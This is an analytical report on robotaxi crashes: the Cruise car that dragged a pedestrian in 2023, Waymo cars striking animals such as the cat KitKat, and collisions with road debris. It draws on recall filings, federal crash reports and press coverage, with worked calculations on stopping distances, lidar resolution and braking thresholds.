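The fullest account of the October 2023 crash is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash, with many passages blacked out. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and was more critical of the car's driving.

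The Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. By then, the car had tracked her for about 30 seconds and correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Its software predicted she would be out of its lane in time, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while she crossed in front of it. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule on slowing down for people in crosswalks.

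The woman reached the Nissan's lane and stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way. At about that moment, the Cruise car's software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that implied they might collide, but it checked only whether either path conflicted with the Cruise car's own. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

For the next 1.7 seconds she was on the Nissan, first on its bonnet and then tumbling onto its roof. The software classified and tracked her only intermittently from then on. She landed face down in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. The software had no steady track of a pedestrian, but it detected that something was occupying the space and triggered the brakes. The brake command came late, about half a second after she landed, and the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit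 her.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only if it had sent the brake command by the time she landed. No system recognises a new obstacle instantly, so this alone does not show that the car should have stopped in time. However, the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed, in view of the car's cameras, and by the same calculation a brake command at any point in between would have been early enough. Exponent still concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. It does not explain in the published text how this conclusion fits with its calculation.

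A typical human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent put the time to react to an unexpected hazard at night at two to three seconds, and the braking time at 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Even at the fast end, the total is

2.0 s + 1.1 s = 3.1 s

which is slightly more than the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan hit her. But this assumes that the driver reacts only to that impact. A driver who had slowed on seeing a woman stranded in the next lane would have had more time. Koopman treats her stopping there as one of several warning signs that the software missed, and Exponent lists the car's failure to anticipate her return to its lane as a contributing factor.

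The most serious error came after the impact. Cruise's software could respond to a collision by keeping the car where it was or by pulling over, depending partly on which part of the car had made contact. It determined the point of contact from the object's tracked position just before the impact. At that moment the woman was so close and so low that the lidars detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

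The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath. Koopman judges that this greatly worsened her injuries.

Labeling the woman more consistently as a pedestrian would not have changed the software's decision to pull over, because after a collision it treated everything except motor vehicles and similarly large objects as a vulnerable person, even if it had not classified them. It needed to know where she was. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. The car stopped only because her body was slowing one wheel, and the software interpreted the difference in wheel speeds as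 a fault in the car. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The space under the car is also a blind spot for Waymo, one of whose cars later ran over KitKat, a cat that was beneath it.

Cruise's remote staff, who could see and hear what was happening, connected to the car within about five seconds. By then the car was already pulling over, because the software did not need their approval to move. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision, even if waiting blocks traffic.

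Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and updates the software that detects collisions. Cruise stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary after hitting the woman. The filing describes no changes to address the lost tracking, the late braking or the acceleration towards a person in a crosswalk.

NHTSA had opened a wider inquiry on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road. It had received two crash reports involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* records that the agency closed the inquiry with this recall.

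### Keeping and losing track of what the sensors cannot see

Cruise's software made opposite errors in the two crashes when an object moved partly or wholly out of view. In the bus crash, it kept relying on an old estimate of the hidden front section instead of the rear section, which was in plain sight. In the other crash, it lost track of a woman a few feet away whom a car had just hit. Uber's software also discarded information it needed about the woman in Tempe.

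A rule to remember everything would therefore have helped the woman but not the car behind the bus. In both cases, the software needed an estimate that became less certain the longer the object stayed hidden. It could then have allowed for the bus having stopped, or the woman being close to the car, and waited for better information before moving.

The pickup collision was different, because nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the car lost sight of the pickup. The software had the wrong model of how a towed vehicle follows the one towing it. This case is closer to the bus collision, since the pickup and the bus were both familiar types of vehicle joined to something else that affected how they moved. More accurate labels would not have prevented either collision.

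Other incidents had different causes. In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, the company updated its software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and improved its maps. A wrong map label had also contributed to the Cruise car driving on with the woman beneath it.

In March 2026 one of Serve's delivery robots smashed into a glass bus shelter in Chicago. According to AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot*, the company said all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass. Better path prediction cannot help a robot avoid an object that its sensors miss.

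### How far to trust a recall filing

Most of the public evidence about the bus and the pickup comes from the companies that ran the cars. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, which publishes the report without necessarily confirming the explanation. In its letter acknowledging the bus recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2023), NHTSA asked Cruise to check that the details the agency was about to publish matched the company's records.

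In their filings on the bus, the woman and the pickup, Cruise and Waymo entered "not reported" in the form's field for the cause of the defect. They gave what explanation they had in the description of the defect. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a fuller version of the bus filing, names the company's director of communications as its representative.

The filings are most useful for dates, software versions and the number of cars affected. Their admissions are also fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a defect in its own product. Claims that favour the company, such as that a fault is exceptionally rare or that an update has fixed it, are less credible. They rest on internal tests and simulations, and the filings do not include the results.

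Both companies called their recalls voluntary, but they did not necessarily act without pressure. Waymo wrote in its filing that it was submitting the report to meet its "notification obligations", and it had already discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five occasions. Another recall, over Cruise cars that braked hard when someone approached quickly from behind, followed an NHTSA inquiry into rear-end collisions. Cruise reported that it had spent eleven months answering the agency's requests with documents and videos. NHTSA may therefore know much more about a defect than the published form contains.

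Cruise told NHTSA in a filing that its car "braked aggressively but still made contact" with the woman in the October 2023 crash. Exponent's figures from recorded data show that the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour before it hit her, and Koopman points out that it reached hard braking only after the impact. Cruise's wording, however, suggests that the hard braking came first.

Cruise's first two federal crash reports, on 3 and 11 October, had a more serious omission, as they did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, but that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but none of the officials Cruise had briefed. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports show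 Cruise in the best possible light. Even so, Exponent's report contains several findings against the company, including that an attentive human driver would not have driven on after the impact.

California's motor vehicle department said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a federal crash report on 2 November. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

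## Dogs, cats and wild animals struck by Waymo cars

Waymo's cars have hit dogs, cats and raccoons in California, Arizona and Texas. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo's press statements and its federal crash reports, which are about a paragraph long. Companies write these reports, and NHTSA publishes their wording after removing the day of the crash and any personal or confidential details, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. For three collisions in San Francisco, press coverage adds to Waymo's account.

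### A dog that the software recognised

On the morning of 21 May 2023, a Waymo car hit and killed a small dog on Toland Street. The car was driving itself at about 23 mph, with a test driver behind the wheel, when the dog ran out of a homeless encampment from behind a parked vehicle. Guzman (2023), in *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*, reported that, according to Waymo's initial review, the system had correctly identified the dog, and that the test driver could not see it as it ran out.

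Waymo told TechCrunch that neither the software nor the test driver braked, according to CarSifu's *Self-driving car from Google's Waymo company runs over dog*. CarAdvice's *Autonomous car kills dog in San Francisco* (2023) attributes the same detail to Waymo's report to California's motor vehicle department. The federal report, NHTSA's *Report 30270-5762* (2023), does not mention detection or braking.

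If the software identified the dog, it must have had a class for dogs or for animals in general, even though the dataset that Waymo shares with researchers has neither. A missing class is therefore an unlikely cause of the collision. The timing of the identification matters more, but Waymo's statement doesn't include it.

A car travelling at 23 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 7.5 metres and 1.5 seconds to stop. A dog running at 6 metres per second, for example, would cover the 2 metres between a parked vehicle and a passing car in a third of a second. Even if the car identified the dog correctly as soon as it appeared and instantly braked at full force, it would slow by only about 5 mph before hitting the dog.

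Late identification would explain why the car hit the dog, but not why it didn't brake at all. Waymo said that the dog had taken an "unusual path", running fast towards the side of the car. The software may have predicted that the dog would stop or turn away, as most animals and people do when they reach moving traffic. Or it may have predicted the collision and calculated that braking would not help. In the federal report, the dog ran into the street in front of the car, which fits less well with Waymo's account that it ran towards the side.

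The test driver's failure to brake is only weak evidence that the dog appeared late, since automation complacency may also have slowed the driver's reaction. Waymo concluded from a simulation that the collision was unavoidable.

### KitKat, the cat under a parked car

KitKat was a cat who lived at Randa's Market on 16th Street in the Mission District. The market's owner, Mike Zeidan, had taken him in six years earlier to catch mice, and the cat was well known in the neighbouring bars. At about 11.40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a Waymo car stopped at the kerb outside to pick up passengers. KitKat went under the car, and it ran over him as it left. He died at an emergency clinic soon afterwards.

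Waymo confirmed the collision three days later. It told Mission Local (2025) that it had reviewed the incident and that "a nearby cat darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But two people who had just left Dalva, a bar a few doors away, told the newspaper that the cat, KitKat, had sat directly in front of the car for about seven seconds before he walked under it, and that he was heading back towards the pavement when the rear tyre hit him.

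Waymo's federal crash report, filed in November, is much closer to the witnesses' version. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), the cat left the pavement while the passengers were boarding and sat in the road, partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched near the front of the car and appeared to reach for the cat, which moved further under the car. The pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement. The car then departed, and its rear right tyre hit the cat at a reported speed of 5 mph.

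In December, Zeidan released footage from the market's security camera. The pedestrian was Meg Brigman, a Dalva customer who had stroked KitKat about twenty minutes earlier. She told The New York Times (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025) that she had tried to lure him out, and that the car pulled away while she was still very close to it. Mission Local (2025) reported from the same footage that KitKat spent about 25 seconds under the car, near its front right tyre.

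Mission Local wrote that the video contradicted Waymo's statement, while SFist, in *Newly released video shows moment bodega cat was killed on 16th Street* (2025), considered the statement true because KitKat did run under the car before it drove off. The disagreement is partly about which movement "darted" describes. KitKat moved twice, first to the front corner and then, when Brigman reached for him, further underneath. The second movement came just before the car left, so the statement has some basis. But most readers would have taken it to mean that a cat had run under a moving car without warning. KitKat had been there for nearly half a minute, and Brigman was trying to get him out.

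Waymo could have given a fuller account from the start. Katherine Barna, a Waymo spokeswoman, told The New York Times that the company had watched the car's recording shortly after the collision, and her description of the recording matched the market's video. She said Waymo had left Brigman out of its account to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. That is a reasonable explanation for not mentioning Brigman, but not for omitting how long the cat had been there.

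Waymo's federal report, filed before the video became public, included both the cat's position and the pedestrian. The regulator received a more accurate account than the press did. By contrast, Cruise's first federal reports on the woman its car had dragged contained a serious omission.

Some of the other testimony is less reliable. Kinship's *Waymo Hits San Francisco Dog Weeks After Killing Beloved Bodega Cat* reports that an anonymous caller told the city's 311 complaints line that the car had hit KitKat as he sat on the pavement, but that is not what the video shows. Jeff Klein, who was driving past, told Mission Local that the car had swerved from the kerb through the bus lane and into his lane, faster than he would expect of a human driver. The reported speed of 5 mph does not rule this out, since the car was still pulling away when it hit the cat.

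### What the software would have needed

Barna confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath. She said that Waymo designs them to have no blind spots around the body but that, like cars with human drivers, they have no view of the road below.

KitKat walked up to the car from the pavement before going underneath it, and the car recorded his approach. Waymo did not say in its statement or crash report whether the software detected him as he approached. It may have missed him altogether or detected him and then lost track of him, and these errors need different remedies.

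If the software missed KitKat, the car needed better sensing close to its body. Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* (2025), a newsletter article, argues that driverless cars are weakest at sensing objects within two feet. It claims that lidar typically cannot resolve objects closer than 30 to 50 centimetres, that radar struggles to detect still or slow objects at close range, and that cameras mounted at windscreen height cannot see low objects beside the car. These claims are about robotaxis in general, and they are hard to reconcile with Waymo's statement that its cars have no blind spots around them. Even with full coverage, a cat half hidden by a bumper at night would be difficult to detect.

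If the software detected KitKat and then lost him, it needed to keep a record of him while he was out of sight. Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymo's cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists after it has gone out of sight. She added that driverless cars "don't have a memory". That is too strong, because tracking is a form of memory, and Cruise's software relied on it too much in the bendy bus crash. Her point is more plausible if it is limited to how long that memory lasts. Tracking programs commonly delete an object they have not detected for a set time, and a cat can stay under a parked car for longer than that.

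In principle, a car could infer that an animal is underneath it without detecting the animal there. If the sensors cover the whole area around the body, an animal that disappears at the edge of the car and does not reappear on any side must still be underneath. The software would have to record the disappearance, monitor every side, and keep the car stopped until the animal reappeared.

It would also have to do this before setting off, because anything the sensors picked up after the car began to move would not have helped much. If the car pulled away gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it would reach 5 mph in about 1.5 seconds. By then it would have moved 1.7 metres, roughly half the distance between its front and rear wheels.

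Under this rule, if a cat slipped out unseen between the car and the kerb, the software would keep waiting for an animal that had already left, so the rule would need a time limit or a person to check the recording. Brigman and Zeidan both want sensors underneath the car, which would remove the need to guess whether an animal is still there. According to Changing Lanes, low cameras probably would not last, because they would collect dirt and hit kerbs, and wheels and darkness would often obscure their view.

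The article also argues against making every car pause, scan its surroundings and creep away from the kerb. It says a 15-second check would hold up buses and bicycles, and impatient drivers might run into the back of the waiting car. These are good reasons not to delay every pickup, but they apply much less to a delay used only when the software has detected an animal going under the car, which presumably happens rarely. A warning sound before departure would cost little, but a frightened cat may hide rather than run. KitKat retreated further under the car when Brigman reached for him.

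Brigman was probably the clearest sign that something was wrong. Barna said the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path, so the software appears to have treated her as an obstacle that was no longer in the way. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting what passers-by will physically do and can follow a police officer's hand signals. But he thought the car probably couldn't work out that a person crouching to look under it might mean trouble.

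The software could have correctly labelled Brigman as a pedestrian and predicted her movements, and it would still have missed the reason for them. Brigman believes that a human driver would have stopped to ask what was happening. That seems likely if the driver had seen her, though a driver looking over a shoulder for traffic might not have noticed her.

Brigman also had no quick way to stop the car. Bystanders who see a problem with a Waymo car can scan a QR code, which opens a page of contact details. She thought about hitting one of the cameras or screaming, but froze. Afterwards she wondered whether she should have stood in front of the car, but her partner told her that would have been far too risky.

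### The dog at Scott and Eddy streets

On 30 November 2025, a Waymo car was taking a family home from a Christmas tree lighting when it hit a small, unleashed dog near Scott and Eddy streets, in San Francisco's Western Addition. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), which matches the collision by month, city and time (8.17 p.m.), records that the car was travelling at 20 mph and that its front right side hit a "domestic animal" in its lane.

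The report does not record where the dog came from, whether the software had detected it or whether the car slowed down. According to Waldron, who covered the collision for a local news site, the father, who was a passenger, wrote on Reddit that he had not seen the dog before the impact and first noticed it when he heard it yelp. He also doubted that a human driver would have avoided it. The case is therefore of little use for judging the software's perception, but it is the best documented example of what a Waymo car does after hitting an animal.

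KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco* quotes posts by a father who was riding in the car with his family when it hit the dog and kept going. He wrote that his wife was screaming and his children were crying while he tried to work out how to stop the car. The screen showed "Thank you" or something similar, and he tapped it a few times without success. The car continued to its destination a few blocks away, where he called Waymo, the police and the city's 311 line. He then walked back but kept his distance because a crowd had gathered and the mood seemed volatile.

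Passengers can reach Waymo's support staff by pressing a button on the screen or in the app, but this passenger was under stress and could not find the button. He suggested to Waymo that the car should check on its passengers if it detects panicked screaming. A manager called him the next morning, offered support and promised that the company would use its data to see whether it could have prevented the collision. Waymo also sent people to look for the dog's owner and offer veterinary help. The city's animal control agency heard that the owners had taken the dog to a vet, who put it down, but the agency could not confirm this. Barna later told The New York Times that the dog had died.

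It is possible that the car did not register the impact. The father put the dog's weight at 20 to 30 pounds. If the dog weighed 12 kilograms and the loaded car 2,400, hitting it at 20 mph would have changed the car's speed by about

20 mph × 12 ÷ 2,412 ≈ 0.1 mph

Ordinary driving routinely produces larger changes in speed than the impact with this dog, so a collision detector that relies on deceleration alone could easily miss it. A better method would be to track the animal until it touches the car and count the contact as a collision even without a noticeable jolt. The same detector could also miss a collision with a toddler, because many toddlers weigh about as much as this dog.

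The car that hit KitKat also drove away, with passengers who had just boarded and had not fastened their seatbelts. There is no public record of whether the software detected the collision in either case. A rule that keeps the car in place after it hits someone, like the one in Cruise's recall, works only if the software first detects the collision.

### The call for local control

On 4 November 2025, eight days after KitKat's death, Jackie Fielder held a press conference outside the market. She represents the Mission District on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. According to KQED (2025), she planned to introduce a resolution that day urging California to let each county's voters decide whether driverless cars may operate there. Companies currently need permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission, but they don't need approval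 from a city or county.

A similar proposal, state senator Dave Cortese's Senate Bill 915, had failed the year before. It would have let cities regulate driverless cars, but lawmakers withdrew it after a committee tried to remove much of its content. Critics had warned of a patchwork of conflicting local rules. Fielder replied that California has hundreds of cities but only dozens of counties. That partly answers the objection, but a single trip can still cross several counties. Later that month, Waymo announced freeway service down the Peninsula and pickups at San Jose's airport, and a trip there from San Francisco crosses three counties.

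Fielder's main argument was about accountability. *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (The New York Times, 2025) quotes her as saying that a human driver "can hop out, say sorry", and she argued that the police can trace one who flees. Waymo compares well with a hit-and-run driver on tracing, since it confirmed both collisions within days and reported them to NHTSA. Her point about getting out of the car is harder to answer. Bystanders carried KitKat off on a bar's sandwich board, and a passenger called for help after the second collision.

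Waymo declined to comment on the resolution. Mayor Daniel Lurie defended the company in an interview, saying that its cars were safer than human drivers. Other defenders pointed out that human drivers kill hundreds of animals in the city every year without memorials or resolutions. The comparison is a fair reply to the idea that driverless cars are unusually dangerous to pets, but it does not show that they are safer for pets. The safety research Waymo cites covers crashes serious enough to hurt people.

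Both sides had other interests in the argument. Fielder has close ties to the Teamsters, a union whose members could lose driving jobs to automation. Before KitKat's death, Grow SF, a political group with links to the technology industry, had found that support for Waymo among the city's voters rose from 44 per cent in September 2023 to 67 per cent in July 2025.

A county vote would decide only whether the cars could operate, but Zeidan seemed more interested in how they should detect animals. He told KQED that if he had a vote, he would use it for more sensors under the car, because "that could have been a child in front".

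### Other animals in the federal crash reports

The federal reports contradict the claim in Changing Lanes that robotaxis hit animals in San Francisco only at low speed, near the kerb, while picking up or dropping off passengers. Changing Lanes cites the dog in 2023, KitKat and a Labrador that survived being hit by a Cruise car in the summer of 2023. But the dog on Toland Street was hit in moving traffic. In NHTSA's *Report 30531-7966* (2024), a Waymo car hit a raccoon on a San Francisco freeway at 61 mph, shortly after its test driver had taken over. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-9177* (2024), a car travelling at 31 mph hit a small dog that was already lying in the road.

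Animals often came into view late. In Tempe, a car was passing stopped traffic when an animal came out between two vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-9822* (2025). NHTSA's *Report 30270-11698* (2025) describes an animal emerging from in front of a parked vehicle on a narrow Austin street with vehicles parked on both sides. In Phoenix, a car had just passed two parked vehicles at 20 mph and was moving back into its lane when an animal came out from in front of the second, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-10957* (2025).

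Others ran across open road, including a raccoon near Austin (NHTSA's *Report 30270-13663*, 2026), an animal that left the kerb at a Los Angeles junction (NHTSA's *Report 30270-15002*, 2026), and what appeared to be a cat in Phoenix (NHTSA's *Report 30270-8120*, 2024). The table compares seven of these collisions.

| Date and place | Animal | Speed (mph) | Where the animal was | Did the car slow before contact? |
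|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, San Francisco | Raccoon | 61 | Ran in from the left; no cover mentioned | Not mentioned; test driver took over |
| June 2024, Phoenix | Probably a cat | 35 | Ran in from the left; no cover mentioned | Not mentioned |
| October 2024, San Francisco | Small dog | 31 | Lying in the road | Not mentioned |
| January 2025, Tempe | Domestic animal | 21 | Came from a gap in stopped traffic | Not mentioned |
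| September 2025, Austin | Domestic animal | 16 | Came from in front of a parked vehicle | Not mentioned |
| January 2026, Del Valle, Texas | Raccoon | 49 | Ran in from the left; no cover mentioned | Yes |
| May 2026, Los Angeles | Domestic animal | 28 | Ran in from the kerb; no cover mentioned | Yes |

Only the two reports from 2026 mention that the car slowed. Waymo's software may have become better at reacting to animals, or the company may have started to include this detail. The reports don't show which explanation is right, because a car may slow down without its report mentioning it. They also give only one speed for each collision, so they don't show how hard the two cars braked.

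Where the animal came out from cover, better classification would probably have made little difference, for the same reason as with the dog on Toland Street. Driving more slowly past parked or stopped vehicles that could hide something is a more useful precaution. The cars in Austin, Tempe and Phoenix were travelling at between 16 and 21 mph, perhaps because they were already taking this precaution, or perhaps only because the streets were slow.

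On open road, the software has more time, but it has to predict where the animal will go. Lanes and crosswalks are little help in predicting a raccoon's path, and an animal may stop or turn back halfway. Small prediction errors matter. The cat in Phoenix ran into the road in front of the car but hit the rear of the driver's side. At 35 mph, a car 4.7 metres long passes a given point in 0.3 seconds, so the cat would have hit the front bumper if it had arrived slightly earlier, or run behind the car if it had arrived slightly later. Moderate braking could have made that collision worse by keeping the front of the car in the cat's way.

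Braking for an animal can also endanger people. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10695* (2025) describes a Waymo car's collision in Paradise Valley, Arizona, with a cat "and subsequently an SUV". The cat had started to enter the car's lane just after a junction. The recorded speed is zero, which suggests the car had stopped for the cat by the time of at least one impact.

Animal collisions are easy to overlook in the federal data. NHTSA's *Report 30270-8632* (2024) records that a Waymo car hit a dog at 12 mph in San Francisco in August 2024. Waymo did not mark the crash as an animal collision when it first filed the report, but later corrected the entry.

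The October 2024 collision is the hardest of these to attribute to an animal's unpredictability, because the dog was lying still in the road and another vehicle had apparently already hit it. At 31 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops within about 21 metres. If the Waymo car was following the other vehicle at a two-second gap, it was 28 metres behind and should have had room to stop. The vehicle ahead may have hidden the dog until the Waymo car was too close to stop. Otherwise, the software either failed to detect a small, low object or detected it and judged that the car could drive over it.

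## Debris on the road: reported collisions and the choice to brake, steer or drive over

Shortly before 1 a.m. one night in December 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco approached a vacuum cleaner lying on its side across the line between two lanes. The car braked, but its front right tyre hit the vacuum cleaner. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9566* (2025) records a speed of 24 mph, no injuries and damage only to the vacuum cleaner. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found what appears to be the same collision, on Bayshore Boulevard, in Waymo's reports to California.

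At 24 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops within about 14 metres. The software may have detected the vacuum cleaner too late, or detected it in time and judged that slowing down was enough. The federal report does not give the detection distance or how hard the car braked.

Most debris lies still, so the software mainly has to work out whether the object could do any harm. Debris has no standard shape, and this often depends on weight and hardness, which the sensors cannot measure. A closed cardboard box, for example, looks the same whether it is empty or full of tiles.

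In slides on crash scenarios, NHTSA (2026) classified 127 frontal crashes in which the automated driving system was on and no other driver was involved. Debris accounted for 17 per cent of the 106 crashes without a test driver and 33 per cent of the 21 with one, or about 25 crashes in all.

### Objects already in the lane

Many federal reports on debris contain little more than a place, a speed and the tyre that made contact. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13506*, *Report 30270-14705*, *Report 30270-14933* and *Report 30270-15157* all describe a Waymo car's front tyre hitting "debris", at 25 mph in Atlanta, 35 mph in Los Angeles, 36 mph in Paradise Valley and 45 mph in Mesa, Arizona. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-14831*, debris in Los Angeles deflated the tyre of a vehicle travelling at only 19 mph.

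A few reports identify or describe the object. On a freeway ramp in San Bruno, California, a car with a test driver hit a scrap of tyre at 64 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-5322* (2023). NHTSA's *Report 30270-8146* says a car in Chandler, Arizona, hit a small round object in the middle of its lane at 44 mph, but does not describe the object further. NHTSA's *Report 30270-5081* records damage to a car that hit cardboard in San Francisco at 12 mph. The cardboard may have contained something heavier or caught a sensor or a piece of trim, though most drivers would expect to drive through cardboard without damage.

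Most of these collisions happened at night. The object was apparently already in the road in 13 reports, and 11 of those collisions happened between 9.50 p.m. and 6.15 a.m. Only three of eight collisions with objects that had just fallen or moved into the lane happened during those hours. This may mean that Waymo's software relies heavily on cameras to notice small objects, since lidar works equally well in the dark. But the reports are few and not a random sample, and robotaxis may do more of their driving at night than other cars. Debris may also lie undisturbed for longer on quiet streets at night.

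The mix of reports has also changed. In June 2025 NHTSA introduced a property damage threshold for less severe crashes, so running over a vacuum cleaner without damaging the car might no longer have to be reported.

### Objects that other vehicles drop or throw

In January 2026 an SUV on a freeway in Mesa struck a trash can, which rolled across the road and hit a Waymo car travelling at 65 mph in the next lane (NHTSA's *Report 30270-13565* (2026)). Three months later, in San Mateo, California, a piece of debris flew over the concrete median from the opposite side of the freeway and landed in a Waymo car's lane. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-14629* (2026), the car was travelling at 63 mph and began to slow before hitting the debris. The car had to be towed.

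Several of the reported collisions involve loose wheels or tyres. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10660* describes a wheel coming off a pickup directly ahead of a Waymo car in Portola Valley, California, at 53 mph, and bouncing back off the roadside barrier. In Sunnyvale, a spare tyre fell off a motorhome and bounced into the car behind, although the car had slowed, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15290* (2026). Stopping completely might not have prevented the collision, because the tyre was moving towards the car.

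Software that treats every unidentified object as stationary, as Uber's did, will mispredict the path of a rolling tyre or trash can. Nothing in these reports suggests that Waymo's software made this error, and in Sunnyvale the car was yielding to a tyre it had evidently detected. In several cases there was probably too little time for any response to prevent the collision. A Waymo vehicle in Phoenix had a very similar collision with a trash can in October 2025 while its automated driving system was not engaged (NHTSA's *Report 30270-11889*), which suggests that better software alone would not prevent all such collisions.

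Some objects fell from vehicles that already looked risky to follow. In Brisbane, California, a hand truck fell out of a lorry whose trailer door was open (NHTSA's *Report 30270-13447*). In Los Angeles, a panel fell in front of a Waymo car from a recreational vehicle that NHTSA's *Report 30270-9126* calls "heavily modified". A careful human driver might have kept further back from both. To do the same, the software would have to detect an open door or a loose panel and predict that something could fall, even though the lane was still clear. It could avoid having to make that prediction by leaving a longer gap behind every large vehicle, but other drivers would often move into the gap.

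Damage from a strike may also be discovered late. After a metal pipe entered a Waymo car's lane in Los Angeles and hit the car at 34 mph, the company learned of the damage only through an additional maintenance inspection, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-15510* (2026).

### How far away a small object is detectable

A lidar scans the scene in horizontal lines, and the space between those lines widens with distance. If neighbouring lines are 0.1 degree apart, the vertical gap between them at 100 metres is

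100 m × tan 0.1° ≈ 0.17 m

or about 17 centimetres. An object 15 centimetres high can fit between two lines and return no points at all. At best, one line crosses it.

At 65 mph, or 29.1 metres per second, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs

29.1 × 0.5 + 29.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 14.5 + 60.5 = 75 metres

to stop. If the first return comes at 100 metres, the software has 25 metres, or less than a second, in which to decide on a full stop. The table shows how little detail it has by then.

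| Distance | Gap between lines | Lines on an object 15 cm high | Lines on a plank 5 cm high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 17 cm | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 75 m | 13 cm | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 50 m | 9 cm | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 25 m | 4 cm | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |

A single line of points is ambiguous, because a slight rise in the road can produce a similar one. But a lidar that scans ten times a second makes about eight more scans while the car covers those 25 metres, and the lines cross the object at a different height each time. The extra scans help to confirm that something is there, but are little help in telling a brick from a crushed box.

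A longer lidar range solves the problem only if the lines are also closer together. At 450 metres, the range Aurora claims for its lidar, a 0.1-degree gap between lines would be 79 centimetres wide. Cameras can have finer resolution, but at night they depend on street lights and headlights. Radar responds well to metal, including harmless drain covers flush with the road.

Debris is much easier to detect in time at city speeds. At 25 mph the car needs only about 14.5 metres to stop, and at that distance five or six lidar lines cross an object 15 centimetres high. If a car hits something that size on a city street, and no other vehicle was hiding it, the software is more likely to have discarded the lidar points or classified the object as harmless than to have received too few points.

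### When braking is worth the risk

The decision to brake can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that the object is dangerous, C_false the cost of braking for a harmless object, and C_hit the cost of striking a dangerous one. Suppose for now that braking always prevents the collision and costs nothing when it is justified. The expected cost of braking is then (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of driving on is *p* × C_hit. Braking is the better choice when

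*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_hit)

The right-hand side is the braking threshold. Take the cost of needless hard braking as 1 unit. A plastic bag on a freeway may have something solid inside, but probably something small, so let C_hit be 5. The threshold is

1 ÷ (1 + 5) ≈ 17 per cent

If the software puts the chance of a solid object in the bag at 3 per cent, it should drive on. A ladder can burst a tyre or go through a windscreen, so let C_hit be 50:

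1 ÷ (1 + 50) ≈ 2 per cent

A car that has clearly identified a ladder should brake. But at 100 metres the software may have only a few points, with perhaps a 5 per cent chance that they come from a ladder. That is still above the threshold for braking, so the car should brake, even though there will be no ladder 19 times out of 20. A car that follows this rule will brake hard for many harmless objects, and its passengers may well think it is faulty.

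The assumption that justified braking does no harm is unrealistic, since a driver behind can run into the car even when it has good reason to brake. If braking always causes 1 unit of harm, the threshold becomes 1 ÷ C_hit, which is 20 per cent for the bag and still 2 per cent for the ladder. Traffic behind the car makes a much bigger difference. With a motorcyclist close behind, needless braking might cause 10 units of harm instead of 1. By the original formula, the ladder's threshold then rises to 10 ÷ 60, or 17 per cent, and the car should not brake hard for a 5 per cent chance. The software can measure the gap behind far better than it can identify what is inside a bag, so there is a good case for letting the threshold vary with traffic.

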